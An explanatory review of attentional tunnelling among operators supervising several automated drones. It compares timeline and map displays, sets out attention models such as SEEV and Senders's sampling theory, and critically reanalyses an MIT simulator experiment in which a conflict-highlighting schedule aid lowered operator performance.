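# Attentional tunnelling in supervisory control: when timeline displays draw operators away from the map

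## What attentional tunnelling is, and what a supervisor needs from a timeline and a map

Attentional tunnelling means keeping attention on one display, task or hypothesis for longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting others. Much of the research concerns pilots, but tunnelling also matters to people who supervise several automated vehicles at once. They often divide their attention between a map of where the vehicles and threats are and a timeline of what each vehicle should do next and when. A supervisor who focuses on the timeline for too long may miss something on the map.

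Suppose one person is supervising four drones from a desk with two screens, a map on the left and a timeline on the right. The timeline highlights a period twelve minutes ahead when drones 2 and 4 will both reach targets and need the operator. Software suggests asking headquarters for a later slot for drone 4. The operator asks, is refused, asks again, and starts to wonder whether moving drone 2 would be easier. Meanwhile, a new threat area appears on the map across drone 1's route. Drone 1 will fly into it in ninety seconds, but nothing on the timeline changes.

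This is supervisory control, which Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe as monitoring a complex system and intervening intermittently through an automated agent. They describe drone control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and payload, while someone or something also monitors the health of the whole system. Each outer loop depends on the ones inside it. One person can therefore run four drones only if software handles the innermost loop completely, since flying even one by hand would take up most of the person's attention. The operator still has to schedule tasks, reroute drones and notice when a plan no longer fits the situation. A replanning event is an unplanned change, such as the new threat area, that forces the operator to alter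 the mission.

The software that highlighted the overlap is decision-support automation, which organises information, predicts problems or recommends actions. Its level of automation is how much of a decision or action it takes over from the operator. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-step scale of these levels in 1978, and Cummings and Mitchell built four versions of a drone scheduling aid that correspond roughly to steps 1, 2, 4 and 6. The most basic was a text table of deadlines and predicted arrivals. The next showed the same information as a timeline. A more active version, something like the one in the invented case, searched the timeline for periods when several drones would need the operator at once, highlighted them and recommended a change. The most automated version made no recommendations but armed and fired weapons by itself once the rules of engagement allowed, showing a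 veto box up to 30 seconds beforehand.

So the most automated aid acted more and advised less, which a single number on a scale does not show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages of work (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. At the last stage, much depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) gives the example of the Patriot missile system, which has one mode in which an operator must approve a launch and another in which the launch goes ahead unless the operator rejects it within about 15 seconds. Under a veto rule like the second, an action can go ahead simply because the operator was looking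 elsewhere.

### What each display shows

*The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, by Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, describes a simulator with both a timeline and a map. The invented case uses the simulator's layout. The map is a flat picture of the area, updated in real time. Diamonds mark the targets, each with a high, medium or low priority. Yellow-striped circles mark threat areas, which can grow, move, vanish or appear without notice. Each drone's colour shows what it is doing, and the operator can reroute it by dragging a point on its path.

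The timeline gives each drone a horizontal bar covering the next 15 minutes. Coloured blocks on the bar mark the phases of the mission, and a black rectangle marks the predicted arrival at a target. The most important block is the time on target (TOT), the scheduled window in which a drone must act at a target. This window can be very narrow. Cummings and Mitchell give the example of a drone that must drop its weapon in one short interval because friendly forces may be in the area at all other times. A TOT conflict occurs when the windows of several drones overlap, so that the operator would have to handle them at once.

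| What the supervisor needs to know | Timeline | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Which drone must act next, and by when | Yes, for the next 15 minutes | No; colour gives only the present action |
| Whether two drones will need attention at once | Yes, as overlapping blocks | No |
| Whether a drone will be late | Yes, when the arrival mark misses the window | Only by estimating from distance and speed |
| Where a drone is | No | Yes |
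| Whether a threat lies across a route | No | Yes |
| Whether a drone has stopped | Indirectly, if its predicted arrival slips | Yes, to someone who watches for long enough |

The actual screens do not completely separate timing from location. The timeline shares its screen with a panel that lists each drone's latitude, longitude and course, and the map has a mission clock beside it. But an operator would have to work out from the panel's numbers whether a drone was about to enter a circle, and is unlikely to do so while negotiating a time slot.

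The two displays are also linked. Rerouting drone 1 around the threat lengthens its path and may make it late, which shows on the timeline, but rearranging the timeline does nothing about the threat. Researchers usually call what the operator needs here situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The operator in the invented case has projected what will happen to drones 2 and 4 rather well but has not perceived the present danger to drone 1.

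In the simulator, operators had good reason to look far ahead, because a request to delay a TOT was almost certain to succeed 15 minutes before the deadline and certain to fail when the deadline was imminent. But the software's predictions were less reliable 15 minutes ahead than five, and some of the distant conflicts an operator might spend time on would never have happened.

### Wickens's definition

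The standard definition of attentional tunnelling comes from the psychologist Christopher Wickens. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) defines it as staying with one channel of information, one diagnostic hypothesis or one task goal for "longer than optimal", judged by how much the person can expect to lose by ignoring the alternatives.

A channel is a source of information, such as a display or part of one. The operator who never looks left is tunnelling on a channel. The neglected channel can also be on the same screen. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee concluded that some of their operators had fixated on future conflicts at the expense of the present. Those operators could also miss a late arrival that was visible on the same timeline.

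An operator can tunnel on a hypothesis, or explanation of what is going on, even while checking both screens regularly. Suppose drone 3 has stopped moving and the operator blames a slow data link. The operator is tunnelling if they keep testing the link and never ask whether the drone is circling because it has lost its target. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe something similar at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where controllers facing hundreds of alarms concentrated on several wrong hypotheses and ignored some of the information that did not fit.

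A task goal is what the person is trying to get done, in this case removing one conflict. People can keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped being useful. After the second refusal, it may make more sense to return to the map and accept two busy minutes later on.

The harder part of the definition is "optimal", because staying on one task is often correct, even though every look at the timeline takes time away from the map. One possible standard is that attention has stayed too long once the probability of a neglected event, multiplied by the harm of responding to it late, exceeds the benefit of a few more seconds on the current task. If replanning events arrive at random, on average once every four minutes, an operator who spends 30 seconds on the timeline has about a 12 per cent risk that at least one will begin unseen. Over two minutes, the risk is about 39 per cent. Whether either figure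 is too high depends on how quickly a new threat can reach a drone and how much the operator loses by leaving the schedule partly repaired.

Because the definition depends on expected loss, a bad outcome does not prove tunnelling. An operator who glances away from the map for five seconds and misses a very unlikely event has just been unlucky, but ignoring the map for ten minutes is tunnelling even if nothing happens in that time. Experimenters mostly observe outcomes, so this gap between the definition and the usual measures matters for almost all of the evidence.

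In *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016), sixteen people memorised sequences of numbers or colours on a tablet while listening for a call sign. They received positive feedback only for the memory task. The paper defines tunnelling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. This measures neglect, but participants who earn points for only one task may be right to neglect the other, in which case they would not be tunnelling by Wickens's standard.

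### Attentional and cognitive tunnelling

Some authors use different terms for attention stuck on a display and attention stuck on a task. Wickens and Yeh (2018), in *Display Compellingness*, a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, link attentional tunnelling to the physical world and cognitive tunnelling to a single task among the many a pilot faces. The distinction is useful because an operator can look at the map while mentally composing the next request for a delay. An eye tracker, which records how often and for how long the operator looks at each area of interest (a defined region of a display), would then suggest that the operator was monitoring the map well.

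Researchers use these terms loosely, however. Wickens and Yeh themselves also call it cognitive tunnelling when a flight display holds a pilot's attention, and Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, use the term in the same way for head-up displays, which project symbols over the view through the windscreen. A dissertation, *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), treats the two names as synonyms. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2016), in *The role of time on task in multi-task management*, describe cognitive tunnelling as a possible result of extreme resistance to switching tasks. Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues (2024), in *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, define the state by its most dangerous symptom, pilots' inability to detect visual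 alarms because they are focused on the task, which is much narrower than staying somewhat too long on a schedule. It is least confusing to use attentional tunnelling as the general term and cognitive tunnelling for the form in which a person stays locked on one task or line of thought, wherever they are looking.

The two names also suggest different causes. Wickens and Yeh study compellingness, a display's tendency to attract and hold attention at the expense of other displays and tasks, and look for its causes in features such as realism, motion, colour and three-dimensional perspective. Compellingness differs from salience, which is how strongly a single item stands out by its colour, contrast, motion or sound. Operators look at a compelling display more often and for longer, whereas a salient flash may draw one glance.

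*Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, lists immersive three-dimensional displays, interest in the task and absorption in troubleshooting as sources of cognitive tunnelling. A timeline of coloured bars has little realism and no depth. If it does hold operators' attention, part of the reason may be that they are absorbed in untangling the schedule, which is a kind of troubleshooting. In that case, toning down the colours would only partly reduce the tunnelling.

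### Failures that resemble tunnelling

A missed threat can have several other causes, and they call for different remedies.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible because attention is engaged elsewhere. In a well-known video demonstration, viewers following a basketball game overlook a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers test for it with an unexpected event, one that participants have not been told to look for. Inattentional blindness concerns a moment of perception, whereas tunnelling concerns how a person spends time. Tunnelling may cause inattentional blindness, but it can also happen to an operator who switches between displays at sensible intervals. In the drone case, the operator turns to the map to adjust drone 3's route and does not see the striped circle in front of drone 1. Begault and colleagues also mention inattentional deafness, in which a demanding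 visual task makes people miss a sound, so an operator may miss a spoken warning too.

In change blindness, a person fails to notice that something has changed. An operator who looks back at the map after twenty seconds on the timeline might see the threat circle clearly but not realise that it has doubled in size. The circle grew while the operator was looking away, so the operator saw no movement that would have drawn attention to the change. Checking the map more often would help somewhat, and marking whatever had changed would probably help more.

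Wickens and Yeh call a display compelling if it draws attention towards itself, and call something a distraction if it draws attention away from a source of information. These definitions overlap, since any pull towards the timeline is also a pull away from the map. In the drone case, the practical difference is whether what draws the operator's attention is part of the job. A colleague's conversation about lunch is a distraction, but the TOT conflict is real work, so the operator can neglect the map for a long time and feel diligent throughout.

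Boredom is nearly the reverse of tunnelling. A bored drone supervisor misses the threat because there has been nothing to do on either screen for an hour. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran four-hour sessions in which a simulated group of vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and the runner-up, only 1 per cent behind the winner, periodically switched back. The total time away from a display may therefore matter less than the length of each absence, at least when little is happening.

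Automation bias is the hardest of these to tell apart from tunnelling. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe it as accepting a computer's solution as correct while disregarding, or not looking for, evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, as when the drone operator follows the advice to delay drone 4 without checking whether the new slot creates another conflict. It also produces errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. An operator who ignores the map because they assume the software would have flagged any danger to drone 1 makes an omission error, but to an observer looks the same as one whose attention is stuck on the schedule. Wickens even counts complacency about automation among the conditions that create tunnelling. To separate the two, an investigator would have to find out what the operator believed the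 software was monitoring.

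## What theories of attention predict about two competing displays

Whether an operator has stayed on the timeline too long depends on how often they should check the map. John Senders, a pioneer of human-factors research, argued mathematically that people should look at a source of information in proportion to how fast it changes.

### Looking as often as things change

Senders asked people to watch four or six dials and press a button whenever a pointer passed a limit. Each pointer had its own bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement, so some drifted while others jittered. According to a theorem from communications engineering, an observer can reconstruct a signal only by sampling it at more than twice its bandwidth. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second therefore needs about one look per second.

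*On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) describes how closely people followed this rule. With four dials, they looked at each pointer at a rate about 2.44 times its bandwidth, just above the theoretical minimum, and the correlation between bandwidth and looking was 0.98. Only five people took part, but a later replication with modern eye-tracking gave similar results.

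The theory also implies a limit on how much one observer can monitor. If each look at the 0.48-cycle pointer lasts 0.3 seconds, that dial takes up about 29 per cent of the observer's time. If the shares for all the dials add up to more than 100 per cent, the observer cannot keep up, however well they divide their attention.

Bandwidth here means unpredictable change, not movement. A drone crossing the map at a steady speed moves constantly but gives the operator no new information. The operator learns something new when a threat area appears or a drone stops. The timeline also moves steadily as time passes, but it provides new information only when an arrival mark slips or a new conflict appears. By Senders's rule, operators should look more often at a busy-looking display only if it also shows more unpredictable changes.

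Senders did not think that people look at fixed intervals. In one of his alternative models, each look falls on a dial at random, with a probability equal to that dial's share of the total bandwidth. Eisma and colleagues give an example in which the slowest of four dials gets 6.7 per cent of looks. If each look lasts 0.3 seconds, the average gap between looks at that dial is 4.5 seconds, but about one gap in ten lasts more than 10 seconds by chance. One long gap between looks at the map is therefore weak evidence of tunnelling.

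In another model, when an observer next looks at a display depends on what they saw there last time. Senders compared this to reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. A sensible reader looks up sooner if the baby was near the edge, heading towards it or moving quickly. An operator who has just seen all four drones in open airspace can look away from the map for longer than one who has seen a drone heading for a striped circle.

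### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

A source can change often without mattering much. Wickens's SEEV model keeps Senders's bandwidth as one of four influences on where people look next. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates human operators. Their formula for the probability of attending to an area of interest (AOI) is:

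P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display and its surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property guides the operator. The sum can exceed 1, so it is easier to read as a score for comparing areas than as a probability.

- Salience (S) belongs to an event, such as an alert. The software's scale runs from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing.
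- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head. The software divides the angle to the new area by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something new there, with event rate as a stand-in. The ratings none, low, moderate and high become 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1.
- Value (V) is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to it, added up over all the tasks.

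An invented example shows how these terms can conflict. Suppose that keeping drones away from threats has an importance of 0.7 and keeping to the schedule has 0.3. The map is highly relevant to safety and slightly relevant to the schedule, which gives it a value of 0.8. The timeline is highly relevant to the schedule and irrelevant to threats, so its value is 0.3. Both displays have moderate expectancy, all the weights are 1, and the operator is looking at the timeline with the map 45 degrees away. If the eyes move in proportion to the scores, the results are:

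| Terms included | Map score | Timeline score | Chance that the next look is at the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectancy and value | 1.47 | 0.97 | 60% |
| Effort as well | 0.97 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Effort and a flashing warning on the timeline | 0.97 | 4.97 | 16% |

The first row is closest to what the operator should do. In *Discrete task switching in overload* (2015), Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria note that SEEV can serve as a model of where people ought to look for the most important information, and that experts follow it more closely than novices. Expectancy and value determine where people ought to look. Salience and effort also affect where they do look, sometimes for reasons unrelated to importance, although a well-designed alert uses salience to direct people to something valuable.

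A flashing conflict warning most directly raises the timeline's salience. It may also raise expectancy, because the operator learns that the timeline often shows new information, and value, if resolving the conflict is urgent. The warning does not change the effort of looking at the map, but that effort still discourages an operator who is looking at the timeline from switching. Effort would equally discourage switching away from the map, so it explains reluctance to move between displays rather than a preference for timelines.

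The jump in the last row is large because the salience scale runs to 4 while the other terms stop at 1. A real warning might have much less influence. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, point out that people can miss a salient alert, depending on task demands and the surrounding display. Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, argue, mainly from earlier research, that salience has little effect on trained supervisors doing familiar work. They also complain that different versions of SEEV give very different results, depending on which factors the modeller includes and how.

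In the NASA software, a salient event also stops attracting the simulated operator's gaze once the operator has looked at it and detected it, so something other than the event's salience must explain why a real operator is still looking at the timeline four minutes later.

A related model by Wickens and colleagues describes how people switch tasks when they cannot do two at once. They combined 25 estimates from laboratory studies and found that people stayed with their current task about 60 per cent of the time when they could have switched. That preference alone would not produce long neglect of the other task. If people made a fresh choice every 0.7 seconds, the shortest time on a task that the model assumes, they would stay ten times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. Something else about the task must keep people on it, and the model's candidates include interest and priority.

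### Will the operator notice the threat?

SEEV predicts where people look, but a supervisor also needs to notice particular events. N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) predicts whether and how quickly they will. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used SEEV to move a simulated pilot's eyes around a cockpit at two fixations per second. They then introduced an event with its own salience, expectancy and value. The eyes' distance from the event varied, so 1,000 runs gave a range of noticing times. If the eyes did not reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counted it as missed.

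As a rough illustration, 7.5 seconds allows 15 fixations. If each one independently had a 20 per cent chance of landing on the map, the operator would miss a new threat area about 4 per cent of the time. If the chance were only 5 per cent, the operator would miss it 46 per cent of the time, so a modest-looking loss of attention to the map can cause a large rise in missed events.

The researchers compared N-SEEV with pooled results from 25 cockpit simulation studies. Across six conditions, predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because with only six points a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it best fit an earlier experiment and these same pooled results. It would need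 to be reset for drone supervision, where a threat area may stay on the map for minutes and a late look is still useful.

The researchers used N-SEEV to simulate a compelling display, a three-dimensional "highway in the sky" that shows pilots their route as a path to fly along. They raised the expectancy and value of the main flight instrument to their maximum, and the model then predicted that pilots would miss more events outside the window, as they did in the studies. But these settings represent the extra looking as a response to useful information, so N-SEEV can predict that a display will cause people to miss things without showing that they spent too long on it.

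### How long is too long?

A simple calculation can estimate how long is "too long" between looks at the map. Suppose events arrive on the map at random at a rate of r per minute, each minute of delay in noticing one does c units of harm, and each look at the map does s units of harm through lost work on the timeline. The operator looks every T minutes and spots everything that has happened since the last look.

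Looking every T minutes means 1/T looks per minute, at a cost of s/T. An event is equally likely to occur at any point between looks, so it waits T/2 minutes on average, and the delays cost rcT/2 per minute. The average total cost per minute is therefore:

s/T + rcT/2

Looking more often increases the first part and reduces the second. The total is lowest at T = √(2s/(rc)), where the two parts are equal.

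In an invented example where r = 0.5 (one event every two minutes), c = 8 and s = 1, the best interval is about 42 seconds.

| Time between looks at the map | Cost of looking, per minute | Cost of delay, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 42 seconds | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 90 seconds | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 minutes | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

We can now measure how much an operator loses by waiting longer than optimal between looks. An operator who looks every five minutes loses 7.4 more per minute than necessary. Smaller departures from the optimal interval lead to much smaller losses. An operator who waits 90 seconds, more than twice the optimal interval, loses no more than one who checks every 20 seconds, so an experimenter should hesitate to call the longer wait tunnelling.

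Checking the map every five minutes would be best only if each look carried a penalty of 50 instead of 1, the same penalty as responding to one event more than six minutes late. If nothing on the timeline justifies that, an operator who waits five minutes between looks is neglecting the map. A longer interval may be right if a real conflict is about to cause serious harm. With s = 4, the best interval doubles to about 85 seconds.

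Unlike in Senders's rule, four times as many events justify only twice as many looks here, because the operator is trying to limit losses rather than reconstruct everything that happens on the map.

Researchers have compared real monitoring with an optimum of this general kind. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to people's attention in a flight simulation where automation handles one of the tasks. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time, which does not fit the usual explanation that they had become complacent. People can also look too often. In an experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants had to predict a changing signal and paid a cost for each sample, yet they tended to avoid long prediction intervals even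 when the best strategy required them.

The simple model assumes that one look always reveals an event, but inattentional blindness and change blindness make that doubtful. It also assumes that looks are evenly spaced, although Senders's poolside reader would do better to adjust each interval based on what they last saw. It leaves out peripheral vision and alerts, which could make some looks unnecessary.

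The model's most serious omission for drone supervision is probably the deadline. It treats each extra minute of delay as equally harmful, but a drone that will enter a threat area in 90 seconds suffers little if the operator reroutes it after 30 seconds and may be lost if the operator takes 100. The interval between looks has to be shorter than the warning time minus the time needed to reroute the drone. The operator must also know roughly how often threats appear. Someone who has seen none for an hour may reasonably look less often and then notice the next one too late.

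### Is "compelling" just another word for what people look at?

The claim that operators stay on a timeline because it is compelling is circular if the only evidence that it is compelling is that they stay on it. Iani and Wickens raise this objection to their own research in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*. They reply that investigators can reduce the problem by specifying in advance, independently of how people behave, which features make a display or task compelling.

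This makes the explanation falsifiable. An experimenter could predict that coloured conflict highlights and a recommendation box will hold attention, then compare a timeline that has them with a plainer one showing the same information. If operators neglect the map equally with both, the highlights and box are not responsible for the neglect. Iani and Wickens ran a test of this kind with pilots and a change in the weather, and found the opposite of what the tunnelling account predicts.

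Wickens and Yeh likewise looked for studies with a control display that carried the same information without the supposedly compelling element. But they also accepted displays that a study's authors had simply described as compelling, and relaxed some criteria for studies they thought were still useful, so some of the circularity remains. They suggest developing a scale for people to rate how compelling a display is, compared with a baseline display, while performing a realistic task. The ratings could help if they predicted neglect in a different group of operators. If the same people gave the ratings after noticing that they had ignored the map, the ratings would mostly repeat the result.

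A fair comparison is difficult because a display that looks compelling may also be easier to use. Iani and Wickens suggest that an easier display can free attention for other things. A better timeline could therefore keep operators looking longer because it is compelling, but also let them look away sooner because it is easier to use, and the overall result would not show either effect separately.

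### Separating tunnelling from overload

An operator may also miss a threat because there is simply too much to do. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, distinguishes the demands of tasks from the policy by which people allocate their limited mental resources. Overload occurs when demand exceeds capacity. Cognitive tunnelling is a problem of allocation, and it can occur even when the operator has capacity to spare. The two explanations make different predictions:

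| Test | If the problem is tunnelling | If the problem is overload |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the workload but keep the timeline's compelling features | Neglect of the map continues | Neglect largely disappears |
| Remove those features but keep the information and workload the same | Neglect decreases | Neglect changes little |
| Measure work on the schedule | It stays good, or improves, while the map suffers | It tends to suffer too, unless the operator protects it |
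| See which events operators miss | Events missing from the timeline, even important ones | Lower-priority events first, on either display, if operators prioritise sensibly |
| Prompt the operator to check the map | The operator copes with both displays | Something else slips |
| Record the gaps between looks at the map | Long gaps even when there is time to look | Gaps lengthen as total demand rises |

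No single row is enough to distinguish tunnelling from overload. An overloaded operator who sensibly protects the schedule may look like one who is tunnelling on it, and a plainer timeline may change the workload as well as how strongly the display draws attention. Overload can also contribute to tunnelling. Wickens and colleagues suggest that people under high load may switch tasks less and less, until they stay on one.

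*Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, by Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, shows how hard it is to interpret the time people spend on a task. Just over fifty people divided their time between a simulated robotic arm and a spacecraft's environmental controls, where a decision aid helped them diagnose faults. After six trials, the aid failed without warning. Among people whose arm was on autopilot, the share of time spent looking at the environmental controls during a fault rose from 73 to 83 per cent. They may have been tunnelling, or they may just have needed more time because the faults were harder to diagnose without the aid.

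The task-switching model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in attention across the experiment's eight conditions. But the original model assumed that difficulty repels attention, and the researchers reversed that assumption only after seeing that harder tasks had held people longer. The revised model therefore describes that experiment well but needs testing on new data. Its fit also gives little indication of whether anyone stayed on a task too long, since that depends on what the neglected task was worth.

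Senders's time budget gives a rough way to tell overload from tunnelling in the drone case. If a useful look at the map takes three seconds, looking every 42 seconds uses about 7 per cent of the operator's time. An operator whose other work leaves less time than that is overloaded. One who has the time but ignores the map for five minutes may be tunnelling, or may believe that the software is monitoring it.

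## The simulator experiment in which a schedule aid made operators worse

The main evidence that a timeline can make drone supervisors worse at their job comes from one experiment with twelve people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People who used a timeline that highlighted conflicts and recommended changes had the lowest average scores when the mission was busy, although the researchers had expected it to help. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account, and Cummings and Mitchell published a shorter one in a journal in 2007. Several other papers report on the same twelve people, so their agreement is not replication.

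### The simulator and the mission

The simulator is called MAUVE, for Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment. It has the two screens described earlier, with a chat window below the timeline. Each participant supervised four drones with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes, about four times the pace of a real strike. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. Operators had to arm and fire on time and change the plan when something unexpected happened.

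At each target, the operator had a 10-second window for arming, followed by a 20-second window for firing. Some targets also needed a damage assessment afterwards, which took the drone 45 seconds. On arrival, a drone circled the target until the operator acted. If the operator missed the window, the drone kept circling until someone told it to leave.

The button for requesting a delay was beside the map, not the timeline. The operator picked a target from a list, pressed the button and waited five seconds for an answer, during which the simulator accepted no other request. A refusal produced a sound and a box on top of the map. The chance of approval depended on t, the number of seconds left before the deadline:

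P(approval) = 1 − e^(−t/450)

The formula gives requests an 86 per cent chance of success at 15 minutes, 49 per cent at five minutes and 12 per cent at one minute. Participants did not know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests were more likely to succeed.

Twelve people took part, three for each of the four versions of the scheduling aid: the text table, the plain timeline, the timeline with highlighted conflicts and recommendations (the "recommending timeline" from here on), and the automatic version. The ten men and two women were aged 20 to 42. Nine were air force officers or in officer training, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes, then completed two sessions, one with 7 replanning events and one with 13. In the busier session, two or three events sometimes arrived within a minute.

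The researchers scored each session out of 1,000, with points for targets destroyed and damage assessments completed. They deducted points for hitting cancelled targets, flying through threat areas and returning late.

### What the scores show

The additional replanning events clearly hurt performance (p = 0.001). The effect of the scheduling aid was less certain (p = 0.076 across the four versions). Differences this large would appear about one time in 13 even if the versions were equally good. The researchers could not distinguish the versions with 7 events, but with 13 events the recommending timeline had the worst results.

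The published accounts differ on how clearly the recommending timeline came last. Mitchell and colleagues found that only one of the other three versions, the automatic one, scored significantly higher in the busy session (p = 0.032). Cummings and Mitchell, writing about the same data, say the recommending timeline was significantly worse than all three. In a later paper, Cummings and colleagues leave out the table and the automatic version and report that the recommending timeline did worse than the plain one (p = 0.027). The analysis in the technical report includes a correction for the number of comparisons. Selecting two versions afterwards reduces or removes that correction, which may explain why the later result looks stronger.

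That comparison is based on six people, who can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three users of the recommending timeline had scored below all three users of the plain one, a split that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten. An analysis can reach a probability as low as 0.027 only by making assumptions about how scores are distributed, and three people per group are too few to check those assumptions.

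The experiment also found no significant interaction between the version and the number of replanning events, so it did not show that extra load hurt users of one version more than users of another. With so few participants, it could easily have missed such an effect. The claim that the aid does harm specifically under high load therefore depends on comparisons within the busy session.

The numbers of delay requests fit the researchers' explanation better. Mitchell and colleagues plot them for each condition, and the averages marked on Cummings and Mitchell's version of the graph appear to be as follows:

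| Version of the aid | Requests per session, 7 events | Requests per session, 13 events |
|---|---|---|
| Text table | 1 | 5 |
| Plain timeline | 10 | 16 |
| Recommending timeline | 10 | 27 |
| Automatic firing with veto | 10 | 12 |

These eight figures average 11.4, close to the overall mean of 11.5 in the technical report. In the busy session, users of the recommending timeline asked for a delay almost once a minute. But the difference among versions was again marginal (p = 0.096), as was the result of the test that singled out the recommending timeline (p = 0.065). One person made 41 requests in a single session, and with three people per group, one person can change a group's average substantially.

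### How highlighted conflicts could lower performance

Cummings and colleagues propose a cycle that would explain both the extra requests and the low scores:

1. The timeline highlights future TOT conflicts and mutes the colours of everything else.
2. The operator tries to remove the conflicts by asking for delays.
3. The requests add to the operator's workload.
4. The busier operator relies more on whatever stands out, which is mostly the conflicts, and so makes more requests.
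5. The operator does not see late arrivals in time to do anything about them.

The last step matters because a late arrival is more serious than a conflict. A late arrival guarantees a missed target if the operator does nothing, whereas a conflict only means a busy moment that the operator might manage anyway. Yet the display marked a late arrival only with a small black rectangle in the wrong place.

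This account of how a useful warning could do harm is plausible, but the researchers devised it after seeing an unexpected result, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. The request counts support the second step only in the busy session. With 7 events, users of the recommending timeline made no more requests than users of the plain one, so if the cycle is real, highlighting alone did not start it.

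The fifth step is harder to reconcile with what the experimenters saw. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people using either timeline got their drones to the targets on time about as well as people using the table or the automatic version. They based this on observation rather than a reported count of late arrivals, but much of the case for the cycle also rests on observation.

It is also somewhat unclear what the operators were trying to do. Mitchell and colleagues say that highlighting drew people into improving the whole schedule far in advance when they should have been handling the next few minutes. They also say that people kept requesting a particular delay until the last possible moment, and that most requests met immediate needs. Neglecting the present to worry about a conflict 14 minutes away is a different mistake from refusing to give up on a target two minutes away. Early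 requests succeed more often, so a group that mainly worked far ahead should have had more of its requests approved. The share approved tended to rise with the level of automation, but the versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.623).

Better evidence comes from the time drones spent waiting for the operator, which the researchers divided by cause. A drone could wait while the operator worked on its problem, while the operator finished with another drone, or because the operator had apparently not realised it needed help. This last cause accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

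Once they had turned to a drone's problem, users of the recommending timeline solved it faster than users of the plain one (p = 0.006). In the busy session, however, their drones waited longer than those in the automatic version, both for the operator to notice a problem (p = 0.046) and in the queue (p = 0.009). The aid may therefore have helped operators solve the current problem but made them slower to reach the next one. This pattern is consistent with tunnelling, although the comparison with the automatic version is not entirely fair, because its users had no routine arming and firing to do.

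Cummings and Mitchell (2008) reanalysed these waiting times in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They add that users of the recommending timeline seemed to fixate on predicted busy periods when they had no specific task. If so, they had time to check on their drones but attended to the schedule instead, which would count against overload as the original cause. This too is an interpretation of behaviour. The researchers knew which drone each person had selected with the mouse and assumed that the person was attending to it, so they could not easily distinguish an operator who had forgotten that drone 2 was waiting from one who knew and had decided to leave it.

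### Did they stop looking at the map?

Mitchell and colleagues report that many users of the plain timeline and the timeline with recommendations relied on it to organise their time and rarely looked at the map. In many cases they flew drones straight through threat areas. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed an open window, then discovered that the drone was circling at the wrong target. People with the text table, by contrast, visibly turned their heads back and forth because they had to compare the times in the table with the mission clock on the map screen.

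The head movements are the experiment's most direct support for the idea that a timeline draws operators away from the map, but they are quite weak evidence. Nobody tracked the participants' eyes, and the experimenters who noted the head movements could see which version each person was using. Participants who turned toward the map may also have been glancing at the clock beside it rather than checking for threats.

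The observation that operators neglected the map applies to both timelines. Yet the plain timeline did not produce unusually low scores, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it probably offered the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Neglect of the map therefore cannot by itself explain why the recommending timeline did worse. Either its users neglected the map even more, which nobody measured, or something else lowered their scores.

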